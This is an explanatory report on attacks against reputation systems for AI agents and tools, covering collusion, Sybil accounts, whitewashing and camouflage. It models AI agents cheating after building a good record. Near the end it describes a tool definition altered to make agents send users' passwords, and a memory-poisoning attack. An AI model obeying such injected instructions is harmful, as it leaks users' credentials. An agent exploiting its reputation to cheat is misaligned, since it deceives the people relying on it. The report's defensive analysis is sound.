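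Let α be the share of reliable raters (not the α of the Beta model), β the share of items the user wants to select, and ε the loss of average quality the user will accept. With a probability of at least 99%, the algorithm selects items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible selection, provided that:

- each rater supplies a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴)
- the trusted party supplies a number proportional to log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

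Neither number grows with the size of the community, and α can be well below one half. The unreliable raters may collude and may know exactly how the honest ones behave.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Reliable raters must make their errors independently, which may not hold if they all use the same language model. They must also broadly agree with the trusted party about which items are better, although some can be harsher than others. If items are either good or bad, a rater who is right three times in five is reliable enough. The algorithm assigns items to raters at random, whereas Cairn's raters choose what to rate. The trusted party must rate its items after everyone else has reported, because liars who knew in advance which items it would rate could be truthful about those and lie about the rest.

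The number of ratings is a bigger problem. If 20% of raters are reliable, the target is the best fifth of items and the tolerance is 0.1, the first expression comes to more than six million ratings per rater, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and the second comes to about 2,800. If half of the raters are reliable, the target is the best half and the tolerance is 0.2, the numbers fall to 10,000 and 150. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for ordinary raters is probably higher than necessary. The theorem proves that ratings can sometimes be useful even when most raters are dishonest, but it doesn't give a community like Cairn's a practical method.

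An operator could keep a set of unannounced tests with known answers and use them to check groups of raters who consistently agree with each other. These tests catch raters who lie about many tools, but not a rater who lies only about one untested tool.

### Paying for honest reports

The methods so far try to limit the effect of lies. Another option is to reward honest ratings, which is difficult when nobody can verify what a rater experienced. Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other gives them a reason to hide failures. If a tool works for most people, a rater that has a bad experience should still expect the next rater to have a good one, so it earns more by giving a good rating.

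Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this with a method they call peer prediction. The operator uses each rater's report to calculate how likely another rater is to report a success or a failure, then pays the first rater according to how well that forecast predicted the other rater's actual report. One suitable payment is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to that report.

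In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time. After one good experience, the chance that the next rater also has a good one is 71%. After one bad experience, it is 54%. A rater that has just had a bad experience therefore faces these payments:

| Its report | Payment if the other rater reports good | Payment if the other rater reports bad | Expected payment |
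|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Good (false) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

An honest rater loses less on average, even though the other rater will probably report a good experience. The operator can add a fixed amount to every payment so that raters don't lose money by rating. It can also multiply the payments to cover the effort of testing a tool, or to outweigh a rater's interest in lying.

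Outweighing a rater's interest in lying can be expensive. A rater that has a good experience and reports a bad one loses only about 0.065 points on average. If slandering a competitor is worth one dollar to that rater, each point has to be worth more than $15 to deter the lie. An honest rater's payment would then vary by about $14 depending on what one stranger reported.

Honesty is also a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest. If everyone always reports "good" without trying the product, each rater receives −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A rater that reports "bad" while the others report "good" receives −0.62, so no rater gains by switching. Always reporting "good" is therefore an equilibrium too, even though the reports give users no information about the product. Always reporting "bad" is another equilibrium, but raters receive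 less than they do when everyone is honest.

Miller and colleagues suggest funding each rater's payment from another rater's, so that the group as a whole can't profit by colluding. But then the average payment is zero whether raters are honest or not, and those who skip the testing still save effort. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two raters to coordinate but doesn't help against a habit that all raters share. The final suggestion is to call in an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious.

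The method has other requirements that suit products better than online services. The operator and the raters must agree on how common good products are and how often good and bad ones disappoint. The product's quality must also stay the same from one rater to the next. If a converter breaks between two calls, a rater who honestly reported success loses points because the report produces a bad forecast.

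Trusted ratings help here as well. Miller and colleagues note that an operator that can verify quality itself could pay raters for predicting its findings, and each rater would then do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others did. Checking only some of the reports takes less work but needs much larger stakes. Suppose everyone else always reports "good", and the operator compares one report in ten with a trusted agent's experience instead of another rater's. In the example above, a rater that has had a bad experience would gain from reporting it only if the trusted comparisons were worth about 37 times as many points as the ordinary ones.

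## What can colluding raters and false identities do?

A slanderer working alone can only lower other agents' scores, but colluders can also raise their own. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, members of a colluding group, or clique, answer correctly only for each other, and they rate each other 1.0 and everyone else 0.0.

### Six colluders among twenty agents

Suppose 6 of 20 agents collude. Under random routing, where agents choose whom to call without looking at scores, each agent calls and rates every other agent about equally often. A colluder gets 1.0 from the 5 other colluders and 0.0 from the 14 honest agents it gave wrong answers to, for an average of 5/19, or 0.26. An honest agent gets 1.0 from 13 honest peers and 0.0 from the 6 colluders, for an average of 13/19, or 0.68.

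With 11 colluders among the 20 agents, the order reverses and colluders outscore honest agents, averaging 10/19 (0.53) against 8/19 (0.42). With ten colluders, every agent averages 9/19 (0.47), so a pass mark of 0.5 would fail all 20.

This fits what Chard and colleagues report. Under random routing, their system detected cliques as long as the colluders were a minority, but detection collapsed once they were not. They give no figures for this experiment.

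The result also depends on everyone submitting ratings at the same rate. If each of the 6 colluders rates the other five ten times as often and nothing else changes, a colluder has 50 ratings of 1.0 and 14 of 0.0. Its average rises from 0.26 to 0.78, above the honest agents' 0.68. Cairn would report more confidence in the colluder than in an honest agent (0.96 against 0.86, if every rating has full weight and none has faded), because the colluder has more ratings.

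The table shows how many times the normal rate a clique has to rate its own members to succeed.

| Colluders among 20 agents | To average above 0.5 | To overtake the honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 times | 153 times |
| 4 | 5.3 times | 20 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 6.1 times |
| 8 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

Even two colluders can pass if they are persistent. Colluders in the simulation can't do this, because random routing decides whom they call and each call produces one rating. Chard and colleagues describe no check that a rater made the call it reports, so outside the simulation a clique could submit ratings without calling anyone. Their finding about minority cliques therefore doesn't apply to a live system that lets raters choose what to rate and how often.

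The simulated colluders also follow a fixed rule, so the experiment tests the scoring formula against collusion but doesn't show whether language models would collude on their own.

### One party, many names

Six separate parties who want to collude have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep to it. One party with six accounts doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, and if accounts are free it can create sixty. Limiting how many ratings each account may submit then achieves little, and an honest majority of accounts doesn't show that most of the people behind them are honest.

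In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named the attack in which one participant poses as many, and examined whether a system could prevent it by testing accounts directly. For example, the system could make every account solve a computational puzzle, on the theory that one machine can't solve many at once. Douceur showed that such tests only limit the attacker in proportion to its resources, so an attacker with the computing power of 50 ordinary participants can pass as 50. If the system tests accounts at different times, one machine can pass the tests one after another, and there is no limit. Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since enough false accounts can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

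Cairn's central operator issues the keys that raters need, so it could act as that authority. But the keys only help if one party can't easily obtain many of them. Chard and colleagues don't explain how the operator would ensure this, and they list Sybil attacks as a remaining fundamental threat.

*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of scoring formulas can't withstand false accounts, known as Sybils. The paper treats a community as a network in which each rating is an arrow from one participant to another. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows and ignores who the participants are. No symmetric formula is proof against Sybils, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

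In the proof, the attacker creates a false account for every participant in the network and has the false accounts copy all the ratings. This produces two identical networks. A symmetric function gives each copy the same score as its original, so the attacker controls an account with the same score as the best-rated real participant.

Cairn's formula is symmetric, meaning it treats all raters alike. If 20 honest agents each give the real unit converter a perfect rating, it scores 0.895, and 20 false accounts can give a fake converter the same score. Shrinkage and fading don't prevent this, because they apply equally to honest and false ratings.

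### Starting from somebody trusted

The theorem leaves a way out, which is to give up symmetry and treat some participants differently from the start.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, relies on a few pre-trusted peers, such as the people who set up the network. Each peer divides its trust among other peers in proportion to how well they have served it. A peer's score is the total trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the peers that give it. Since every score depends on others, the system starts with estimated scores and recalculates them until they settle.

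By itself this is still symmetric, and a clique can exploit it. If colluders trust only each other, trust that enters the clique never leaves, and the clique eventually holds all of it. EigenTrust therefore takes a fixed share, a, of everybody's trust in every round and returns it to the pre-trusted peers.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose honest peers mistakenly give the clique a share e of the trust they pass on, and no pre-trusted peer belongs to the clique. The clique's total share of trust then settles at

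(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

With a = 0.2 and e = 0.05, this comes to about 17%. That is still over three times the share honest peers gave the clique, but the formula doesn't depend on the number of accounts in the clique. With a = 0, the clique's share is 100% for any e above zero.

So the clique can gain only by winning more trust from honest peers, and false accounts help only if they win some of that trust. The drawback is that everyone depends on the pre-trusted peers. If one of them joins the clique, EigenTrust gives the clique new trust in every round.

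Other systems limit how much trust can pass between any two participants. Trust flows through a network of links from the agent that asks to the resource it asks about. An attacker can create links of any capacity among its false accounts, but trust can only reach those accounts through the limited links that honest participants have made to the attacker. Ostra uses this idea to limit unwanted messages, SumUp to limit false votes, and Bazaar to limit fraud in online marketplaces.

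### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that pay each other for services. It limits how much money honest agents can lose if the reputation score is wrong, rather than trying to make the score accurate.

AgentValve is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It keeps a network in which each link has a capacity in money, the amount that one agent trusts another with. If agent A wants to pay C $5, it needs a path of links from A to C with at least $5 of free capacity on each, or several paths that add up to $5. AgentValve makes the payment and reserves that capacity. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

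- Positive feedback frees the capacity and adds a direct link of $5 from A to C.
- Neutral feedback only frees the capacity.
- Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity for good.

Any payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one has to cross a link from the honest group to the dishonest group. At any moment, the money that honest agents stand to lose can't exceed the total capacity of those links. In the paper's example, honest agents have two links of 10 to an attacker, so they can lose at most 20. The limit stays at 20 even if the attacker creates four false identities and links them to each other with capacities of 1,000.

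An attacker can also act as a buyer and leave false negative feedback to destroy the capacity between honest agents. To route a payment through honest agents, it first needs a link to one of them, which it can get only by paying an honest provider and giving positive feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most H − 1 times what the attacker has paid honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links the system allows in a path. If paths can have four links, $100 of payments can destroy at most $300 of capacity. This makes slander expensive, but a well-funded competitor might still be willing to pay for it.

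The guarantee about losses depends on several assumptions. AgentValve starts from a set of "TrustRoots", agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and all trust comes from the links they supply. Honest buyers must also give feedback before a deadline. If a cheated buyer doesn't, AgentValve treats the silence as neutral feedback and frees the capacity, so the provider can cheat somebody else through the same links.

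A new provider can buy its first link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so false identities can't get this starting trust for free. But a patient attacker can then serve honest buyers well, and each satisfied buyer adds capacity to its links. The limit grows with the trust the attacker has earned, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays small.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a network derived from 2026 Ethereum transactions and on artificial workloads. With up to 10,000 false identities, buyers' exposure stayed within the limit. Attacks designed to destroy as much capacity as possible reached the proven maximum, so that limit can't be lowered without changing the design. Because the mathematics already guarantees both limits, these tests mainly check that the program does what the proof assumes. They don't show how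 much honest agents would lose in a real market.

Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum prices, which is little for a $50 job but too much for a call that costs a cent. AgentValve also protects only the buyer's money, so it does not guard against errors in a free service, such as a unit converter that mixes up kelvin and Celsius.

### Leaving a bad name behind

An operator can also use a single false identity to escape a tool's bad record, by dropping the old name and returning under a new one. This is called whitewashing. Cairn scores an untried converter above one that usually fails, so an agent that looks only at the score will prefer a bad converter under a new name to the same converter under its old name.

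Cairn's confidence floor keeps the new name out of its recommendations until the operator submits two good ratings from false accounts. An operator who is willing to wait doesn't need a new name, because a bad record fades over time.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how whitewashing harms everyone else. In its model, strangers repeatedly meet in pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see everyone's record, but anyone can freely return under a new name. If the community trusted newcomers fully, a player could cheat, change its name and cheat again. The community therefore has to treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", even if nearly all of them are honest. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better. This distrust harms honest newcomers and everyone who could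 have gained by dealing with them.

Charging a fee for each new name could discourage people from abandoning a bad record, but a fee that deters cheats may also keep out people who can't afford it. Alternatively, an authority could give each person a single name that they can't replace, using cryptography so that even the authority doesn't know whose name it is. People would stay anonymous but couldn't escape their record. For software agents, the authority would have to issue one name per owner rather than per agent, because an owner can make unlimited copies of an agent.

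*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) addresses the related question of when an AI agent with a good reputation gains by cheating and starting again. In the model, a long, good record brings in business. An honest agent earns a share f of that business as a fee in every period, while a cheat takes a larger share θ once, then restarts with hardly any record. The agent values income in the next period at β times the same income now.

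A better reputation pulls in both directions, because it gives the agent more to lose and more to steal. When reputation changes slowly, and without any deposits, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ(1 − β) > f.

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 in their simulations. With these values, an agent that handles $1,000 of business per period can take $700 now or earn $60 every period. If β = 0.9, the honest income is worth $600, so the agent gains more by cheating (ignoring the cost of re-entry and what it could earn after a restart). If β = 0.95, the honest income is worth $1,200, so the agent gains more by staying honest. A strong record is therefore reassuring only if its owner expects to stay in business for a while and cares about its future income.

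Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that has to restart under a new name with one that keeps its old name and part of its record. The agent that restarts generally gains from cheating in fewer situations. This result about whitewashing depends on the model's assumption that newcomers get almost no business, which builds in the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe. In a community that gives untried tools a fair chance, an agent loses less by restarting, so cheating becomes more attractive.

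### False identities on three blockchains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the study of the ERC-8004 standard, provides the best evidence of what happens in an open rating system. It covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch on each in early 2026 to 13 May 2026. Anyone with a blockchain account can rate an agent, except the agent's registered owner or operator. That exception is the only check, and the owner can get around it by opening another account.

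The researchers looked for accounts with a common owner by tracing each reviewer's account back to its first funder. A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers grouped accounts that led to the same source, on one chain or across several. They flagged the grouped accounts as Sybils, removed their ratings and recalculated every score.

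| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
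| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, then, most rated agents have no reputation at all once the flagged ratings are gone.

A shared first funder is weak evidence of a shared owner. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which sends it from its own account, so two strangers who used the same exchange could look like one campaign. The researchers excluded funding that came from smart contracts, but they mention no such step for exchanges, and their discussion of limitations doesn't cover wrongly flagged accounts. They do, appropriately, call the groups "candidate" campaigns.

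The risk seems greatest on Ethereum. By the study's counts, flagged reviewers there wrote about three ratings each, and the others wrote about eleven. Throwaway accounts would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary people who happened to use the same exchange. The study also found that, among Ethereum agents with some unflagged ratings, flagged ratings had raised the median affected score by 11 points. That might be inflation, or it might come from mixed scales, because some reviewers there use 1 to mean "reachable" while others rate from 0 to 100.

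On the other two chains, the reviewers' behaviour supports the flag. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost every kind of agent indiscriminately, including more than 11,000 with no registration file to describe them, so it is hard to see what a customer could have been reviewing.

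The flag also misses some campaigns. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, a kind of funding the flag ignores. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found this group only by tracing the contract's transactions separately.

Automated ratings aren't necessarily dishonest, though. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that a single account had written 645 of the 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents. Liu warns that such concentration doesn't establish malice. A service that regularly checks whether agents are online would leave a similar pattern. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered the median affected score by about nine points, which would be unexpected if they were meant to raise scores. Some of this activity may be an attempt to make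 a new market look busy.

The finding about evidence is firmer because it doesn't depend on who owns which account. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. This doesn't prove that the ratings are false, since the standard doesn't require evidence. The researchers therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol through which software pays for web requests. Only 6.2% had, so the other 93.8% can't have paid any agent that way, though some of them may have rated free services.

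### The price of a better average

The attack costs in the table are so low because most agents have few ratings. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is V. To raise the average to a target T, an attacker needs

n(T − m)/(V − T)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten ratings of 100 to reach 90. On all three chains the median agent needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

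By the same reasoning, pushing the average of n ratings down from m to T takes n(m − T)/T zeros. When T is near the top of the scale, lowering an average to T takes far fewer ratings than raising one to T by the same amount. For an agent with 100 ratings, raising the average from 85 to 90 takes 50 top ratings, while lowering it from 95 to below 90 takes six zeros.

These formulas assume that the system limits each rating to a fixed scale, but ERC-8004 doesn't. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

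On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the median cost of an attack. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but not necessarily profitable, because an attacker doesn't keep the whole $0.70 and most of the agents with suspicious ratings seem to do no business.

ERC-8004 rates agents, while Cairn's live collection consists mainly of tools and data sources. ERC-8004's built-in average has neither shrinkage nor fading, and anyone can rate without asking for a key. Shrinkage raises the cost of faking a high score. In Cairn, an untried tool needs 22 perfect full-weight ratings to reach a score of 0.9, and about five a day to stay there. But at Base's prices, 22 ratings cost six cents. Shrinkage multiplies the attacker's cost by a modest number, so the total stays close to zero when a single rating costs almost nothing. Honest newcomers need just as many ratings,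 and they can't write their own.

### What the defences cost honest raters

Any defence that makes false ratings harder to submit risks making honest ones harder to submit too. That matters because honest raters are volunteers who, unlike attackers, expect nothing in return for their effort.

A system could require proof of use, so that only an agent that has called a tool may rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying each rating to a payment or a confirmed task. The system has to verify the proof, however, because anyone can fill in the field. On Base, 770 ratings claimed a proof of payment, and the paper flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Even a real payment may not prove that the buyer used the agent being rated. Of 669 ratings on Base that gave a payment's reference number, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds money for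 many agents until they finish their jobs, so the payment alone didn't show which agent the buyer had hired.

Requiring proof of payment works better against slander than against self-praise. A rater has to buy from a competitor before slandering it, whereas an operator that praises its own tool pays itself and loses only the transaction fees. The main drawback for honest raters is that the requirement excludes some of them. The community materials API and the unit converter are free, so their users would have no payment to show. An agent that inspected a tool and decided not to use it couldn't post a rating to warn others. A public payment record also reveals which services a laboratory relies on.

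Stakes are deposits that a participant loses if it misbehaves. Gatta and colleagues study deposits by service providers. A deposit helps only if it is cheap to hold. In the example with β = 0.9, suppose the agent deposits 20% of the business it handles. Cheating then brings in $500 instead of $700. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 2% of it per period, honest income falls from $60 to $56 per period and is worth $560, so honesty pays more than cheating. If it costs 5.5%, honest income is worth only $490, and cheating pays more, as it did without the deposit.

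Raters could make deposits as well. The ERC-8004 researchers suggest a deposit that a rater forfeits after losing a dispute. Someone would then have to judge the dispute, and the first agent to report a new fault could lose its deposit for telling the truth, so agents might well choose not to report faults. An agent that rates 100 tools a month and deposits $1 on each for 30 days would also have about $100 tied up and earn nothing for it.

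Capping each owner's influence is the most direct defense against the clique. If the 6 colluders belong to one owner, the system can count their ratings of an outsider as one rating and ignore their ratings of each other. An honest agent's average then rises from 0.68 to 13/14, or 0.93, and a colluder's falls to zero, no matter how often the colluders praise each other. But the system has to know who owns each account. It could group accounts by their first funder, but then all customers of an exchange would share one vote, and an attacker who knew the rule could fund each account from a different source. Checking owners' legal identity would be more reliable, but honest raters would lose their anonymity. The cap would also give a laboratory with 50 agents no more influence than a hobbyist with one, which seems acceptable if the laboratory's agents share the same model and settings and so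 make the same mistakes.

Entry fees are the simplest defense to run. Suppose each account costs $5 and can rate a database once. If six laboratories rate it, a slanderer needs seven accounts to outvote them, which cost $35. That won't stop a competitor with thousands of dollars at stake, and the six laboratories have paid $30 in total to help strangers. A higher fee would deter more attackers but also more honest raters, and with fewer honest raters, an attacker needs fewer accounts. Charging the providers, as AgentValve does, makes more sense because they earn money from a good reputation. Such a fee makes whitewashing expensive, but it does nothing about false accounts that only rate.

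## What happens when a trusted resource turns bad?

Honest raters can only report what a resource has already done. If the unit converter has worked for months, its good record is accurate, but agents can't predict from that record when the operator will start returning wrong temperatures. An operator who plans that switch from the start is using camouflage. A converter can also go bad unintentionally, because its maintainer loses interest or an API it depends on changes.

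Cairn can't distinguish an accidental fault from deliberate cheating. In both cases, bad ratings follow good ones and the score falls at the same speed. The cause makes no difference to the next caller, who gets a wrong temperature either way. It matters later, because a maintainer who repairs the converter will probably try to keep it working, while a cheat who restores it is preparing to cheat again. A cheat can also choose when to start returning wrong temperatures, for example when an unusually valuable request comes in.

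### Flagged, forgotten and flagged again

In Chard and colleagues' simulation, the system detected 95% of camouflage agents within the simulated period and the rest when the researchers extended it.

Flagged agents came back into use, though. When agents favour peers with high scores, a flagged agent gets few calls and therefore few new ratings. Its bad record fades, its score drifts back towards neutral, and other agents try it again. They get wrong answers and rate it poorly, so it is flagged again.

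In the earlier table of 12 days without ratings, the score of a resource with 20 units of zero ratings rose from 0.105 to 0.443, so agents that choose in proportion to score would pick it about four times as often by the end. While the resource stays bad, each return to it does the community little harm, because a single new zero takes the score from 0.443 back to 0.387. The cycle also gives a repaired tool a chance to regain its reputation.

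The 95% detection rate depends on how long the simulation runs, because an agent that has turned bad for good will eventually be found out as long as others keep calling it and rating it honestly. A more useful measure would be how many callers get wrong answers before the agent is detected. Chard and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from their formulas.

### The delay is one half-life

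Suppose the converter has a long, perfect record and receives full-weight ratings at a steady rate, and then it fails on every call. Let n be its effective evidence at the switch and h the half-life. After t days, the good evidence has shrunk to n × 2^(−t/h). New ratings still arrive at the old rate, so total evidence stays at n and bad evidence makes up the rest. The weighted average is therefore

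average = 2^(−t/h),

which reaches 0.5 when t = h. The composite crosses 0.5 at the same moment, because shrinkage never moves a score across the neutral point.

After a tool turns bad, its score takes one half-life to fall below 0.5, however often the tool is rated. The exception is a tool rated less than once per half-life, whose score falls below 0.5 at the first bad rating because that rating outweighs all the earlier ones. With Cairn's three-day half-life and 100 uses a day, about 300 calls go wrong before the score falls below 0.5. Without fading, a tool that had worked well for 90 days could fail for another 90, or 9,000 calls, before its score fell that far.

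Fading also limits how much a cheat can gain by behaving well first. A new tool that behaves well for D days can then misbehave for h × log₂(2 − 2^(−D/h)) days, where h is the half-life. With a three-day half-life, three good days allow 1.75 bad ones, two weeks allow 2.9, and 90 days allow almost exactly three.

These figures assume that every caller notices the fault. If some miss it and rate the call 1.0, the delay grows quickly:

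| Callers who miss the fault | Days until the score falls below 0.5 | Bad calls at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 300 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 425 |
| 40% | 7.8 | 775 |
| Half or more | Never | No limit |

Late ratings also add to the delay. If callers take 14 days to discover a wrong temperature and rate the converter only then, its score doesn't start to fall until day 14 and drops below 0.5 on day 17.

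### Shorter half-lives and falling traffic

A shorter half-life reduces the number of bad calls before the score falls below 0.5, but it reduces the effective evidence, n, by the same factor. At a steady rate of calls, that number is always n × ln 2, or about 69% of n.

| Half-life | Bad calls, tool with 100 ratings a day | Confidence, same tool | Confidence, tool with 1 rating a day |
|---|---|---|---|
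| 6 hours | 25 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 1 day | 100 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 3 days | 300 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

A six-hour half-life would hardly reduce confidence in the busy tool's rating, but it would make the tool with one rating a day almost indistinguishable from an unrated one.

Traffic is unlikely to stay steady after the switch, since agents that remember a failure may leave and a falling score puts others off. With fewer new ratings, it takes longer to outweigh the old good ones. If calls to a busy tool fall in proportion to its average rating, the score takes about four days to reach 0.5. If 90% of callers leave at once, it takes more than ten days. The total number of bad calls still falls, to about 280 in the first case and 104 in the second. But the remaining callers are mostly those with no bad experience of their own, who depend on the score.

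### Cheating without a lasting switch

An operator who makes a resource fail only for short periods can avoid the flag altogether. If the converter repeatedly works for two days and then fails for one, its average moves between 0.59 and 0.74, never falling below 0.5. At 100 uses a day, it gives about 1,000 wrong answers a month, and the operator can continue this indefinitely.

Cheating is even harder to detect from an average rating when it happens only on valuable tasks. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where buyers always reported honestly. Some sellers cheated on large sales and delivered on small ones, making enough honest sales to protect their reputation. They made 26% more profit than honest sellers under the Beta reputation system, despite selling less, and 125% more under TRAVOS. Kerr and Cohen suggest that TRAVOS did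 worse partly because its buyers stopped listening to others once they had enough experience with a seller, and so missed the warnings.

The same attack earned only 35% of honest profits under Trunits, a system Kerr and Cohen designed themselves. A seller there has to put up trust units in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them if it cheats. This makes it harder to build trust through many small honest sales and then cheat on one large one. Cairn doesn't tie trust to the value at stake. It weights ratings by how directly the rater observed the resource, so a failure that ruins a dataset counts no more than one that wastes a second.

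Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Software can complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, then take on one valuable enough to steal from. Separate records for different kinds of task help only if they also separate easy tasks from hard ones.

A score also does not deter a provider that is about to leave, which Kerr and Cohen call the exit problem. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, conclude that exploiting the delay before bad reports spread is an effective exit strategy for such a provider.

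### TrustGuard's answer to oscillation

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), designed a score that makes alternating between good and bad behaviour expensive. They divide time into intervals and combine the average rating in the current interval (R), a weighted average of earlier intervals (H), and the change between them (D = R − H):

trust = αR + βH + γD

The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ (α and β are unrelated to the Beta model). γ is larger when D is negative, so trust falls faster than it rises. In one test, the researchers set α to 0.2, β to 0.8, and γ to 0.05 for rises and 0.2 for falls. With these weights, trust in a resource with a perfect history drops from 1 to 0.6 after one interval of complete failure, while trust in a resource with a history of zeros rises only to 0.25 after one interval of perfect behavior.

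Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making γ larger than β for falls, but in this test it was much smaller. A γ larger than β would have pushed the score below zero at the first drop.

TrustGuard can also give more weight to bad intervals in a resource's history, which amounts to taking the harmonic mean. Nine intervals at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.82 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. This makes it hard for an attacker to offset one bad interval with nine good ones, and just as hard for an honest operator who had an outage.

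Srivatsa and colleagues simulated attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units. They measured the burden on an attacker as the average amount by which its behaviour exceeded the trust it received. Without TrustGuard's safeguards, this burden was close to zero, because trust rose and fell with behaviour. With TrustGuard, it increased sharply with the length of the memory. Memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals produced burdens in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02, so the memory needs to be longer than the attacker's cycle.

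The researchers found that an attacker who knows the memory's length needs the least effort if it times its switches between good and bad behavior to match that length. Switching at random times took more than twice the effort. To lengthen the memory using little storage, the researchers stored recent intervals individually and grouped older ones into longer and longer blocks, so that eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. With a ten-interval memory, an attacker recovered its reputation from 100 bad time units in ten good ones. The longer memory prevented this, though an attacker can still wait until its bad behavior is no longer remembered.

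Cairn has no sharp cutoff to exploit, but its memory is so short that a tool that cheats once a month has a nearly clean record each time.

### Raters who are honest until it counts

A rater can use camouflage too, by reporting truthfully until its ratings have influence and then lying. This helps the rater only in systems that give more influence to raters with a record of accuracy, as TRAVOS does. Cairn gives new and long-standing raters the same influence, so a liar there gains nothing by reporting truthfully first.

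*Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much harm such raters can do by measuring how many bits of information a user gains from an adviser's ratings about what the adviser really saw. Each observation is equally likely to be good or bad, so an adviser known to be honest provides one bit per rating.

Suppose half of the advisers are honest, each adviser gives ten ratings, and the user learns after each rating whether it was true. The dishonest half tell the truth for a while and then always lie. By the paper's formula, the user still gains nine of the ten possible bits of information, no matter when the lying starts. The first lie reveals that the adviser is dishonest, and after that the user can reverse its ratings.

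Unpredictable lying does far more damage. The most harmful strategy mixes truth and lies from the first rating, with lies more likely than truth, and in this example it leaves the user only about four bits of information. Attackers would have to outnumber honest advisers by more than a thousand to one to hide all the information. If the user never finds out which ratings were true, an honest phase doesn't help the attackers, because it only gives the user accurate information.

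The result is only partly reassuring. Wang and colleagues assume that users know the attackers' strategy and draw the right conclusions from it, but ordinary reputation scores don't reverse a liar's ratings. The measure also counts every rating equally, so it doesn't capture how much an attacker can gain from one well-placed lie.

### The same name with different contents

An MCP tool comes with a definition, a short text that describes, for the agent's language model, what the tool does and what inputs it needs. Suppose a user approves the converter, and a month later its operator adds a line to the definition with an instruction for agents to include the user's passwords in every request. The name and address haven't changed, so Cairn still shows the old record. The conversions are still correct, so a rater that checks only the temperatures will keep giving high scores.

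AI agents have even more parts that can change. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists the model, the prompt, the memory, the tools, the code that coordinates them and the context in which the agent runs. An operator can replace any of these while the agent keeps its name and rating. A model provider may also update the model without notice, or an attacker may tamper with the memory. The paper cites an attack, MINJA, that planted false memories using only ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success rate.

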